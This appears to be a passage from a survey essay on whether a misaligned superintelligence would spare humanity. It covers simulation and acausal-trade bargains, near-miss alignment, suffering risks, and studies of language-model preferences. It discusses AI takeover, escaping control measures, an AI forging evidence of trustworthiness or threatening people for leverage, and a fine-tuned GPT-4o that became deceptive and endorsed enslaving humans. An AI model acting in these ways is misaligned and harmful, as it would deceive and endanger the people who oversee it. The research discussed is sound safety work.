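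Nelson also admitted that hardly any human would give in to such an argument. The philosopher Adam Elga examined a human version in 2004, in which Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil, unsure whether he was the duplicate, should surrender too, but Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't actually surrender in that situation.

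The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general idea "anthropic capture" in the book *Superintelligence*. An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave as its simulators would want. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists this among methods of controlling what an AI can do, alongside confining it and setting hidden tripwires. Unlike confinement, the possibility of being in a simulation could still restrain an AI that had escaped and taken over the world. Turchin adds that simulations could be nested, so even an AI that got out of one couldn't be sure it had reached reality.

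### Matolcsi's offer

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) relies on reward instead of punishment. Suppose humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, settles a large part of the universe, and then runs many convincing simulations of civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does.

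To earn a reward, the AI has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does so, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and at best it gets a server to run on. Because the planets are real, the offer should appeal even to an AI that wants paperclips.

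Matolcsi's plan requires the AI to make a binding change to its own goals before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. Soares thinks a mature superintelligence could easily tell, for instance by solving problems that need more computing power than any simulation could supply. To make the change last, the AI would have to solve much of the alignment problem, which could take it a long time.

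Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward of ten planets in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. An AI would get two planets if it preserved only a small free population, or if it kept everyone only as uploads and the uploads were conscious. It could earn up to ten more planets for changes to Earth that the inhabitants didn't mind.

Ten planets would be far too little to offer the AI if sparing people delayed its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources from a year's delay, even if alien rivals were taking territory. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to build a fund of up to a ten-millionth of humanity's resources, or about 400 galaxies by Nesov's count.

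One commenter objected that nobody today can bind their descendants to provide the promised reward, just as an adult will ignore a childhood vow to spend every future penny on comics. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of their money on comics. Another commenter pointed out that the AI wouldn't know whether people would keep the promise either. If it thought the chance was 50%, the offer would lose half its value, but the simulators could make up for this by doubling the reward.

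### How large the reward has to be

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these writers. Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation, and r the reward it would get there for sparing people. Let c be what it would lose by sparing them in the real world. Both r and c are shares of the cosmic endowment. The AI spares people if:

p × r > (1 − p) × c

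If c is one billionth and p is one in a thousand, the reward must satisfy:

r > 0.999 × 0.000000001 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is about a millionth of the endowment, or 4,000 galaxies, to compensate for a possible loss of four.

The simulators could raise p by running more simulations, but they would then have more AIs to pay. Suppose a share q of civilisations like ours succeed at alignment. Each of them runs n simulations and divides a total reward R equally among the AIs in them. For every real AI that takes over, there are then qn ÷ (1 − q) simulated ones, each of which can earn R ÷ n. When these figures go into the first inequality, n cancels out:

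q × R > (1 − q) × c

For an AI that simply wants as many resources as possible, the total reward and the success rate matter, but the number of simulations doesn't. If a tenth of civilisations succeed, each successful one needs to set aside only nine billionths of its resources. If one in a million succeeds, each needs to set aside about a thousandth, and if only one in a billion succeeds, each needs to set aside almost all of them.

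The inequality assumes that the AI values resources outside its own world as much as those inside it, and that it values twice as many resources twice as much. It leaves out rival simulators who might reward different behaviour. It also leaves out deaths during the takeover, when an AI racing to win could gain far more from violence than the simulators would deduct.

A commenter on Matolcsi's essay suggested that a misaligned AI that won could also simulate its own early life many times and reward the copies that ignored people. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would use far more resources than the simulations, and that people would offer more than the AI would. This is because someone who wants to save Earth may happily give ten planets for it, whereas an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give ten to get one.

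### Trade without contact

Matolcsi considers the scheme essentially acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate. Each agent acts on a prediction of what the other would do, and never sees whether the other keeps its side of the bargain. For example, an aligned AI in one world might make some paperclips because it predicts that a paperclip-maximising AI in another world would spare people in return. The paperclip-maximising AI spares people because it predicts that the aligned AI would make paperclips only for an AI that does so.

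Both sides gain from a bargain if they value resources differently. Many people care far more about saving one inhabited planet than about adding ten to a civilisation that already has billions. A person who wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, would think it a bad deal to give up ten planets to save one, because the ten could support more lives. Matolcsi accepts this and expects people with more ordinary loyalties to make the trade.

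Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggested designing an AI so that others could easily trade with it. Developers who didn't know how to give it human values would add a mild wish for distant civilisations to build some trivial object, perhaps a one-megabyte data file, which Bostrom calls a "cookie". An alien superintelligence could make cookies with almost no effort in places the AI could never reach. In exchange, the aliens would get some influence over what the AI did here, and those who cared about humans could use that influence to protect them.

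Bostrom gives the AI this measure of success, where U₁ is the number of galaxies it uses for its main goal and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie:

U₁ × (1 + 0.1 × U₂)

Suppose the AI holds 100 billion galaxies and nobody has built a cookie yet. Bostrom writes that it would give up as many as a billion galaxies to persuade 1% of alien AIs to build one. The formula actually gives a tenth of that:

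100 billion × 0.1 × 0.01 = 100 million

Bostrom then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the gain, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values determine 1% of their decisions. These assumptions leave people with 100 galaxies, although the paper says a thousand. That would still be enough to make up for years of delay.

The scheme requires developers to succeed in installing the extra wish in an AI whose other goals went wrong. Bostrom says an ordinary paperclip maximiser might not trade at all, for instance if it cared only about paperclips it had made itself.

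### How the AI makes decisions

Whether an AI would accept any of these offers depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to turn beliefs and goals into choices.

| Decision theory | What the AI considers | If it might be simulated | If it is sure it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What its action will bring about | Spares people if the expected reward is large enough | Ignores distant payers |
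| Evidential | What its action would be evidence of | Much the same, but it may simulate itself to shift the odds | May spare people, if that is evidence that others will pay |
| Functional or updateless | Which general policy gets it the most | Compares total payments with total losses | May still spare people, if the payment depends on its policy |

A causal AI is therefore open to Matolcsi's simulations but not to acausal trade alone. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could well reason causally, and so wants to run many simulations, even though the number shouldn't matter to an updateless AI. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, which proposes rewarding AIs that are kind to weaker beings, expects the idea to influence most causal AIs, as well as most updateless AIs whose wants have an upper limit.

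Soares argues that people often mistake the third kind of AI for a friendly one. It cooperates only with someone whose behaviour depends on its own, so it would betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock does the same thing whatever the AI does. People who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will repay them are like the rock in this respect. Soares thinks that if they understood its mind well enough to tell, they could probably build an aligned AI instead.

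That objection is strong against bargains that people might try to strike today, but much weaker against Matolcsi's proposal, in which an aligned superintelligence does the checking.

Soares also expects these AIs to refuse threats, since agents that give in attract more threats. Nelson's original plan to switch off disobedient copies looks like a threat. Matolcsi tries to avoid making one by ensuring that even an uncooperative AI ends up no worse off than if nobody had simulated it.

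### Soares's objections to the payers

Even if an AI would accept payment, somebody has to be able and willing to offer it. Soares doubts that a successful humanity could identify which AIs to pay. The AI in one failed world might want paperclips, and the AI in another might want giant gold obelisks. The number of possible goals could be enormous, and the survivors wouldn't know which AI had killed their counterparts.

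Matolcsi replies that they don't need to know, because they can simulate how civilisations build AIs and reward whatever AIs result. If paperclip maximisers make up 1% of the real AIs, they should also make up about 1% of the simulated ones that get rewarded. A paperclip maximiser then gains on average from a policy of sparing people, even though no one has singled it out. This seems to answer the objection, provided the simulations produce roughly the right mix of goals.

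Soares also thinks those offering the bargain might have better uses for their resources. He guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because more people can enjoy things together. Several readers found this implausible. One said that two rooms with a trillion people each would be virtually as good as one room with two trillion. Matolcsi adds that those offering the bargain needn't all agree, since a small minority could provide the resources.

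A more serious difficulty is how rarely alignment may succeed. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the universe into branches, and the people offering the bargain could be in a branch where alignment succeeded. Soares points out that being 20% confident of success doesn't mean that 20% of branches succeed. Humanity's competence may already have determined the outcome, so that nearly all the branches starting from today fail together. If success needed 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, people in the successful branches couldn't obtain even one star for humans in the failed branches by offering everything they had.

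Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that Soares's own career is evidence against such long odds. Chance events affect who is born and who falls ill, so if one researcher's work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, successful branches must be vastly more common than 75 coin tosses would imply. But by the second inequality above, a success rate of one in ten billion would still be too low to cover a loss of a billionth. Branches that split off decades ago may have done better, though Soares thinks the people in them would have many more doomed populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

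Greenblatt prefers a wider scheme, in which many civilisations across the universe insure one another against their own AIs. In Soares's rough summary, each successful civilisation spends a millionth of its resources on those that failed. If one in a thousand succeeds, and transaction costs and rival bids reduce the value by another factor of a thousand, each failed civilisation gets a trillionth. That is the bottom of the range for small concern, so it might save uploads or a small group, but probably not a livable Earth.

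Soares thinks civilisations' failures may be correlated, because a problem too hard for humanity may be too hard for most species. He also thinks people would be relying on others' charity. When Matolcsi argued that our willingness to trade resources is partly what saves us, Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue someone and claims some credit for being the sort of person who would do the same.

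Greenblatt accepts Soares's case against getting a large share of the universe but says it doesn't rule out a tiny one. Soares repeatedly uses the example of half the universe, which an AI would be reluctant to give up, whereas human survival might take a billionth or a trillionth. When he does discuss smaller shares, he argues that an AI could deny even one star to the people who released it if it became sure enough that they weren't checking its intentions. That argument rules out a bargain with those people, but not one with a distant civilisation or simulator. Soares's main objection to the second kind of bargain in the original essay is that the AI might accept rival bids instead, and he acknowledges that his numbers could be wrong.

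Greenblatt seems right about this. The objections show that nobody should count on such a payment, but they don't make it negligible. In a later debate with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that the share of aliens who would pay out of obligation is "not vanishingly small".

### Selling people to aliens

Soares thinks a simpler deal is more likely. Before killing everyone, an AI might scan people's brains in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the scans. It would sell them for resources it could use, and the buyers might give the scanned people somewhere to live. Nobody would have to simulate anything in secret or trust a prediction about another universe. Soares argues that Matolcsi's simulators could do the same. They could show themselves, buy the people for one star and give the people another, instead of hiding and paying an AI two stars for sparing one.

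Matolcsi guesses that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, so they and the AI would take tens of millions of years to meet even if both spread at nearly the speed of light. The AI could store scans of people for that long with few resources, but it might keep only a sample if it thought the aliens would offer nearly as much for a thousand people as for eight billion.

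An AI might instead spare people to make a good impression on civilisations or simulators it hasn't met. *What can we say about the cosmic host* discusses Bostrom's later idea that some set of these may dominate the universe at the largest scale. An AI that expected to deal with them could treat its makers well to show that it was trustworthy. But this would prove little if the AI could kill everyone and forge the evidence.

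### What would survive, and who else might bid

Matolcsi's main offer would leave people alive and free on Earth, which counts as survival on any reasonable definition. Whether storing scans of people counts is much more doubtful, since under Greenblatt's definition a person whose scan nobody ever runs is dead. Cappelen and colleagues would presumably say that humanity had gone extinct even if aliens ran the scans millions of years later.

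Friendly aliens could also recreate people in their own simulations without buying anything. Soares doesn't think it's honest to tell people that they won't really die because a copy might wake up elsewhere. He is willing to mention the possibility of alien buyers, but not in every warning about AI, just as people don't mention possible immortality whenever they advise someone to wear a seat belt.

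If distant buyers can bid for humans, hostile ones can too. A commenter on Soares's argument worried that aliens with frightening moral views might pay an AI to do things to human bodies or minds. Even a buyer with no ill will might want scans of people for experiments, and could run the same person thousands of times. Soares expects many bidders, few of them friendly to humanity, so he expects a future that is "weird rather than nice".

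An AI could also threaten to mistreat people in order to extract resources from a civilisation that cared about them. If that civilisation reliably refused, the AI would have little reason to make the threat, but a mistaken prediction on either side could still lead to terrible harm. Hostile bargains seem less likely than friendly ones, because any species that fears its own AI has a reason to support insurance for the creators of AIs, while few would have a reason to offer resources in exchange for human suffering. However, the victims of a hostile bargain could end up worse off than if they had died.

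For this reason, a commenter advised Matolcsi against committing to the scheme now. People could wait until they had an aligned superintelligence to help them think it through. Matolcsi agreed not to make an unconditional promise, but worried that once people were safe, they would no longer feel much need to save anyone else.

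## AI systems that are almost aligned

An AI that cared about people would need no incentive from aliens or simulators to spare them, but it might care about them in the wrong way. In a near miss, developers give an AI some of the values they intended but leave out or distort at least one that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be far worse than people living on in a world slightly worse than the one they hoped for. Some researchers think a near miss could cause more suffering than an AI with no interest in people at all.

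### Four kinds of partial success

Partial success at alignment could produce at least four different kinds of AI.

| What the developers achieved | What would probably happen to people |
|---|---|
| All human values, but at low weight | They would live well on a small share of the universe |
| Most human values, with one missing | They might live in a world that seemed good in most ways but had lost nearly all its value |
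| Good behaviour in training, but not beyond it | Nobody could tell in advance, because training never revealed what the AI wanted |
| Respect for people who already exist, without wider human values | They would survive with some freedom, while the AI used nearly everything else for its own purposes |

In the low-weight case, an AI might hold all of human morality but give it little weight. It would use almost all its resources to make paperclips and the small remainder as a wise and generous person would. People who hope that a little concern would be enough often seem to picture an AI like this. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with fragments of human values is quite different. They think it would be hard to give an AI the right values even at a tiny weight.

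They therefore reject the idea of a single scale from misaligned to aligned. A model that acts kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, because many different minds could behave that way. Suppose a chatbot wanted above all for people to express approval. While it could only talk to them, it would mostly try to give good answers. If it could redesign brains, it could get approval much more reliably, perhaps by breeding something like the office creatures in AI 2027. It would have behaved well in training because it had so few options.

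### What one missing value could do

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a near miss, from *Value is Fragile*, is an AI that has almost every human value but never gets bored. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. The essay also describes a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

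Yudkowsky argues that an AI could learn successfully without wanting novelty for its own sake. A mind needs to explore only until further searching stops being worthwhile. After that, it does best by repeating the best option it has found. People want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to build an AI that lacks only this one value. Developers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost certainly keep the AI from acting until they had finished. They use the example to argue that a mind could share most human values and still produce a terrible future.

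The example is less convincing as a threat to people now alive than as an illustration of how one missing value could waste the rest of the universe. An AI with every other human value would presumably respect people's wishes, and most people would ask it to stop repeating the same day. To trap them, it would have to override those wishes or change people until they no longer minded.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about futures in which no AI has rebelled. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Such a world could still have a serious moral flaw that few of its inhabitants noticed. It might mistreat digital minds, for instance, or stay within one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives.

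The essay suggests treating the value of a future as the product of many factors, so that a very low score on one of them ruins the total. Moderate shortfalls also add up quickly. If a future scored 80% on each of ten factors, it would achieve only about 11% of the possible value:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

These percentages come from a demanding definition. A near-best future counts as more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than the other future for certain. Many people would refuse to risk a hundred billion happy lives on such a gamble, and the essay says that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. But someone who rejects its way of measuring value can still accept that a good future requires much more than survival.

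### An edited humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example is an AI that ends up with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like conservationism. Observers might call these drives humane. Once the AI became superintelligent, it might pursue its strange form of curiosity without any conscious experience, and preserve a version of humanity edited to suit its tastes.

The two authors compare this to how people might treat nature if they had the power to redesign it. Even committed conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat their hosts alive. They want to preserve nature, but they also want less suffering, and that changes what they would preserve. An AI that wished to preserve people would likewise have other wishes, which would affect what it preserved.

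Whether humanity survives being edited by an AI depends on the edits. Completely rewriting people without their consent would count as death under Greenblatt's definition, while slightly changing everyone's temperament might not. An AI could also leave living people unchanged and edit only later generations. Everyone now alive would then survive, but their descendants might be unrecognisable.

### Why the target may be narrow

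Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They doubt this would happen, but they ask how such an AI might interpret those words, to show how easily concern for people could go wrong.

An almost aligned AI might grant every wish that fit within an energy budget, and so destroy humanity when somebody wished for it. It might keep people apart so they couldn't kill one another, but let most of them ruin their minds with careless wishes. It might build people a small world and satisfy their desires for cruelty and revenge as well as love. It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change but keep nudging them towards its own odd tastes. If it decided that all animals matter nearly as much as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that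 are the most numerous animals. To save matter, it might upload everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, letting the first people to master the system rule as dictators until the stars burned out.

At least four of these seven futures include living people who are not uploads, so the list supports the claim that a slightly caring AI would give people a bad future better than the claim that it would leave nobody alive. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer the futures as illustrations, and they expect that a real AI would never start caring about people in any of these ways.

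In an exchange with Christiano reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, Soares made a similar argument. He asked what an AI that satisfies preferences should do with a baby, and whether it should let the baby grow up. An AI could easily work out which answer humans would consider right, but Soares argued that it might care about satisfying preferences in some other sense, and so have no reason to act on that answer.

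Christiano thought this gave a misleading picture of how values work. If people tried to help weaker creatures and the creatures clearly hated it, most people would try something else. He thought only an unusual kind of utilitarian would insist on help that the creatures considered as bad as murder.

Soares was more worried about creatures with inconsistent preferences, who might agree to each change and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He noted that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit to them permanently if they had the power. Christiano replied that ordinary respect for people's autonomy would be enough to keep an AI from killing them, and that the AI wouldn't have to work out what they would want if they were wiser.

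Christiano's reply is persuasive about survival, because people who gradually reach a strange future through their own choices are still alive. But it doesn't resolve Soares's worry about how well they would live.

A narrow target can be easy to hit if someone aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet powered flight is common because engineers designed for it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could hit the target in principle. Developers wouldn't need to list every human value. They could instead try to build an AI that wants to do what people mean, though it would still need the right idea of who "people" are and what they are trying to do.

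The two authors think it even more important that the AI let people correct it when they discover a mistake, even if the correction would completely change what it does. They think this willingness is hard to preserve as an AI grows more capable, and doubt that companies racing one another with today's training methods will achieve it. Their pessimism therefore depends more on how companies train AI than on how small the target is.

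### Pseudokindness

An AI might leave people alive even if it doesn't share most of their values. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring, even slightly, whether weak agents who happen to exist get what they want. Soares thought that word carried too many associations and called the property "pseudokindness" instead. Nesov later adopted the term and tried to describe the property more precisely.

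Nesov's first approximation is strict non-intervention. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give that system some computing power, and let it run indefinitely. A better version would allow contact with the outside world, but only if it wouldn't corrupt the people inside. Nesov thinks this shouldn't be described as satisfying preferences, because an AI that tries to satisfy preferences looks for ways to intervene. A pseudokind AI would offer people acceptable options and avoid manipulating them.

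*Being nicer than Clippy*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. Niceness in this sense sounds much simpler than the full set of human values, since it requires no understanding of humour or friendship.

If pseudokindness is a fairly simple property, survival may be much easier to secure than a good future. The AI wouldn't need to know what makes human life worthwhile, because people would pursue their own values with whatever resources it left them. Many of the mistakes on Yudkowsky and Soares's list come from an AI trying to give people what they want, so an AI that mostly left people alone would avoid those mistakes.

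But leaving people alone is also dangerous. Strict non-intervention could lead to the simulated dictators on the same list. Nesov acknowledges that a closed system can destroy itself, as humanity might by building dangerous AI. A pseudokind superintelligence would therefore need some policy for protecting people from one another, which brings back some of the difficult judgements that made the target look narrow.

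Pseudokindness also wouldn't give people much power. *Levels of Doom* distinguishes extinction, disempowerment and a truly good future, which it calls eutopia. In eutopia, biological humans can choose to become far more capable beings, with no fixed limit on how much they matter in the long run. Under disempowerment, an AI might let some people become more powerful, but only in "purely ornamental roles". The difference might seem small to someone content with a long and comfortable life, but it would be an enormous loss to someone who wants humanity to shape the universe.

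### Whether respect for people would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, thinks an AI that respects existing people might lose that respect as it reflected on it. Caring about others could turn into caring about every mind that might exist, with no priority for those already alive. Or the AI might come to prefer an idealised human, as different from real people as sweets are from fruit. Habryka doesn't expect the AI to experience this as giving up a value. He compares it to modern people, who stopped making sacrifices to the gods because they no longer think "gods" is a useful concept, not because they became harsher than their ancestors.

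Christiano answered that most people wouldn't abandon nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they thought about it for longer. Greenblatt also found it implausible that humans, on reflection, would kill people who wanted to go on living. Habryka's comparison shows how a value can disappear without anyone rejecting it, but the belief in gods was a mistake about what exists, and people do exist. To stop caring about people's wishes, an AI would have to decide that they don't matter or that "wishes" is a confused idea, and it isn't obvious why reflection would usually lead there.

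Competition might also remove a weak concern for people over many generations. A commenter in the same discussion expected that AIs would build successors and that the ones best at seizing resources would multiply. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared mostly about long-run power could compete just as hard and act on its other concerns later. That wouldn't help people if an all-out race had already killed them, but Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before that happened.

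A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that if an AI had real respect for existing minds, alignment would be 90% solved, because the hard part is getting from an AI that kills everyone to one that doesn't. Greenblatt thought a small preference of this kind was reasonably likely to appear by default, even if companies worked on alignment only as much as their products required. The reader asked whether that would make alignment fairly easy, since developers would only have to strengthen a preference the AI already had.

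Strengthening an AI's preference for respecting people might be difficult, because developers would have to distinguish real respect from behaviour that merely looks respectful, and reinforce only the former. They might not get the chance if the preference became visible only after a takeover.

The objection is much stronger against anyone who claims to know how to produce pseudokindness deliberately. A reliable method for doing so would be a major advance in alignment. Greenblatt claims only that training might produce some pseudokindness by accident. That would require no such method, but people couldn't count on it happening.

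### Near misses that cause suffering

People who want to help animals sometimes harm them. In the Buddhist tradition of mercy release, a person buys a captive animal and sets it free. Some organisations now order large numbers of birds from dealers for release, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. Hunters trap birds for this purpose only because other people care about the birds.

Brian Tomasik uses this example in *Near miss*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, to show how partly successful concern can do more harm than indifference. The essay cites an earlier explanation of near misses by David Althaus (2014). *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) raises a related worry about "ill-aligned" AI and argues that avoiding a few terrible outcomes should be easier than achieving one ideal outcome. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical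 Suffering*, also treat vast suffering as a danger distinct from extinction.

An AI with no interest in people might fill the universe with paperclips, which can't suffer. The concern is that an AI with most human values would be more likely to fill it with conscious beings, and might get something about them wrong. Tomasik gives two examples.

In the first, which he calls SignFlip, developers give an AI a perfect numerical measure of human values, V, and tell it to make V as large as possible. An error puts a minus sign in front of V, so the AI makes V as small as possible. It then spreads through the galaxies, creating the worst things people can imagine. The more accurately the developers had specified V, the worse the result would be. If activists had persuaded them to include the welfare of insects, the AI would torment insects too.

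Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, but mentions a human error of the same kind. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the technical staff whether an email warning about hackers was real. A staff member replied that it was "a legitimate email", and later said he had meant to write "illegitimate". The hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of random letters would have done no damage.

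In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each region would contain far less suffering than under SignFlip, because the AI wouldn't be trying to cause any, but the total could still be enormous.

Tomasik also calculates how small the chance of SignFlip would have to be for it not to matter. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering could then prevent at most that millionth. With probability p, however, the sign flips and the AI creates as much suffering as it can. On average, the goal does more harm than good if:

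p > 0.000001

The comparison is lopsided because an AI could create far more suffering than would otherwise exist. Someone who wanted more happiness and cared nothing about suffering would have much less to fear from a flipped sign, because an AI that minimised happiness could remove only the little that would otherwise exist. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall.

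The same reasoning suggests that alignment research could at first raise the risk of near misses. The risk is highest somewhere between no research, which would leave AIs' goals too far from human values for a near miss, and perfect research, which would align them fully. Nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower the risk.

One reply is that engineers can guard against the simplest errors by using memory that corrects flipped bits and having independent teams specify an AI's goals separately. Tomasik also mentions the principle of "separation from hyperexistential risk", which recommends making an AI's design so different from any that would cause outcomes worse than extinction that no small error could turn one into the other. These precautions work best against errors like SignFlip and would help less against a subtly mistaken idea of happiness, which every team might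 share.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses would cause more suffering overall than total failures. A near-miss AI might understand enough about human values to avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, such as torture. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid causing them, and might simulate suffering minds if that helped it make paperclips. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create fewer conscious beings than an aligned AI would. Tomasik says that something close to SignFlip could still be bad enough to outweigh these considerations, even at a very low probability, but has no firm opinion on whether it does.

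Perfect alignment with human wishes would not rule out enormous suffering either. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that an AI aligned with society's present values could preserve and amplify their flaws. Tomasik notes that many religious believers have considered eternal torture a just punishment, and that vengeful impulses are common among liberals too. He still considers drift in human values less dangerous than an AI's errors, because people share basic instincts that make the worst goals unlikely.

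In most of these cases, the victims would be minds that the AI created, which could vastly outnumber the people alive today. Under MisconfiguredMinds, everyone now alive might survive in good health while the AI filled other galaxies with misery. Under SignFlip, however, an AI that minimised human values might keep people alive to torment them.

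## What tests of today's models show about concern for people

Nesov expects AIs to pick up some regard for people from human writing, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such regard to be badly distorted. Nobody can study an AI that has taken over the world, but researchers can test what today's models write about human lives and whether it affects what the models do.

### What models say they prefer

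Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and made them choose. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often a model picked each option. They then gave every outcome an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, so that this formula matched the choices as closely as possible:

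P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model picks each outcome half the time. If the gap equals the combined spread, it picks the better one about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, and the largest almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have coherent values, some of them alarming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force.

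To compare lives, the researchers varied the number in each group, N, and fitted a curve whose constants, a and b, differed between groups:

value = a × ln N + b

On a curve like this, every tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same value. Going from one survivor to 8,000 would therefore add about 39% as much value as going from one to eight billion (ln 8,000 ≈ 9.0, ln 8 billion ≈ 22.8). An AI that really valued lives this way would have a strong reason to save some people but a much weaker one to save everyone. This extrapolates far beyond what questionnaire answers can establish, but it fits the worry that an AI might be content to keep a small reserve of people.

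The same study also tested impatience, which could stop a slightly caring AI from waiting while it moved people to safety. Models chose between $1,000 now and other sums paid up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then flattens as the delay grows. An AI that discounted this way would mind a month's delay to something due tomorrow, but a month's delay to a galaxy it expected to reach in a billion years would reduce the galaxy's value to it by only about one part in 12 billion. It might still be unwilling to wait for matter close to Earth. The study also didn't test delays longer than five years.

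Later work undermined the most striking numbers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same comparison between countries. The model again favoured some nationalities on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when given a five-point scale.

The results also depended on the question's wording. The original question asked which of two pieces of good news the model preferred, without saying that the people in the other option would die. A reader who reran the published code got a rate of about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life with that wording, and 1.7 when the question stated that those people would die. The reader also found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years for "you" far more than for "you" described as an AI assistant, so the apparent selfishness may partly come from a model answering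 as a person would. One of the original researchers reported that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) replicated an earlier study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several, and found similar trouble. The earlier study had used a single prompt, which asked "Should I pull the lever?" and named the dilemma without describing it. After the replication removed these quirks, all four OpenAI models it tested converged on pulling the lever.

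Models seem to rank outcomes consistently when the question stays the same. It is much less certain how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. That strength is what matters for human survival, because an AI might prefer that people exist and still refuse to give up a galaxy for them.

### Whether those preferences affect a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for something it claimed to value. They first ranked the preferences of seven newer models, and the rankings predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving a number of lives in a particular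 country. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models also did no better when offered an outcome they favoured than when offered nothing. They could have done better, because simply asking them to try hard improved their work, but the prospect of saving lives they had ranked highly did not.

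The models' work did get worse when winning would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may reflect that training more than a general concern for people. An AI could spare humanity because it wants people to exist or because it objects to killing them. The experiment still found some sign of the second kind of motive, and none of the first.

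### Narrow training that makes a model hostile

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave it extra training on a narrow set of examples. They trained it to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then produced statements that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

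One of the researchers described the control experiments in a talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on the same flawed code mostly produced none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. The model seems to have learned from the betrayal of the user, since the flawed code alone didn't have this effect. The misaligned model also still refused most harmful requests, unlike a "jailbroken" model, whose safety training someone has bypassed.

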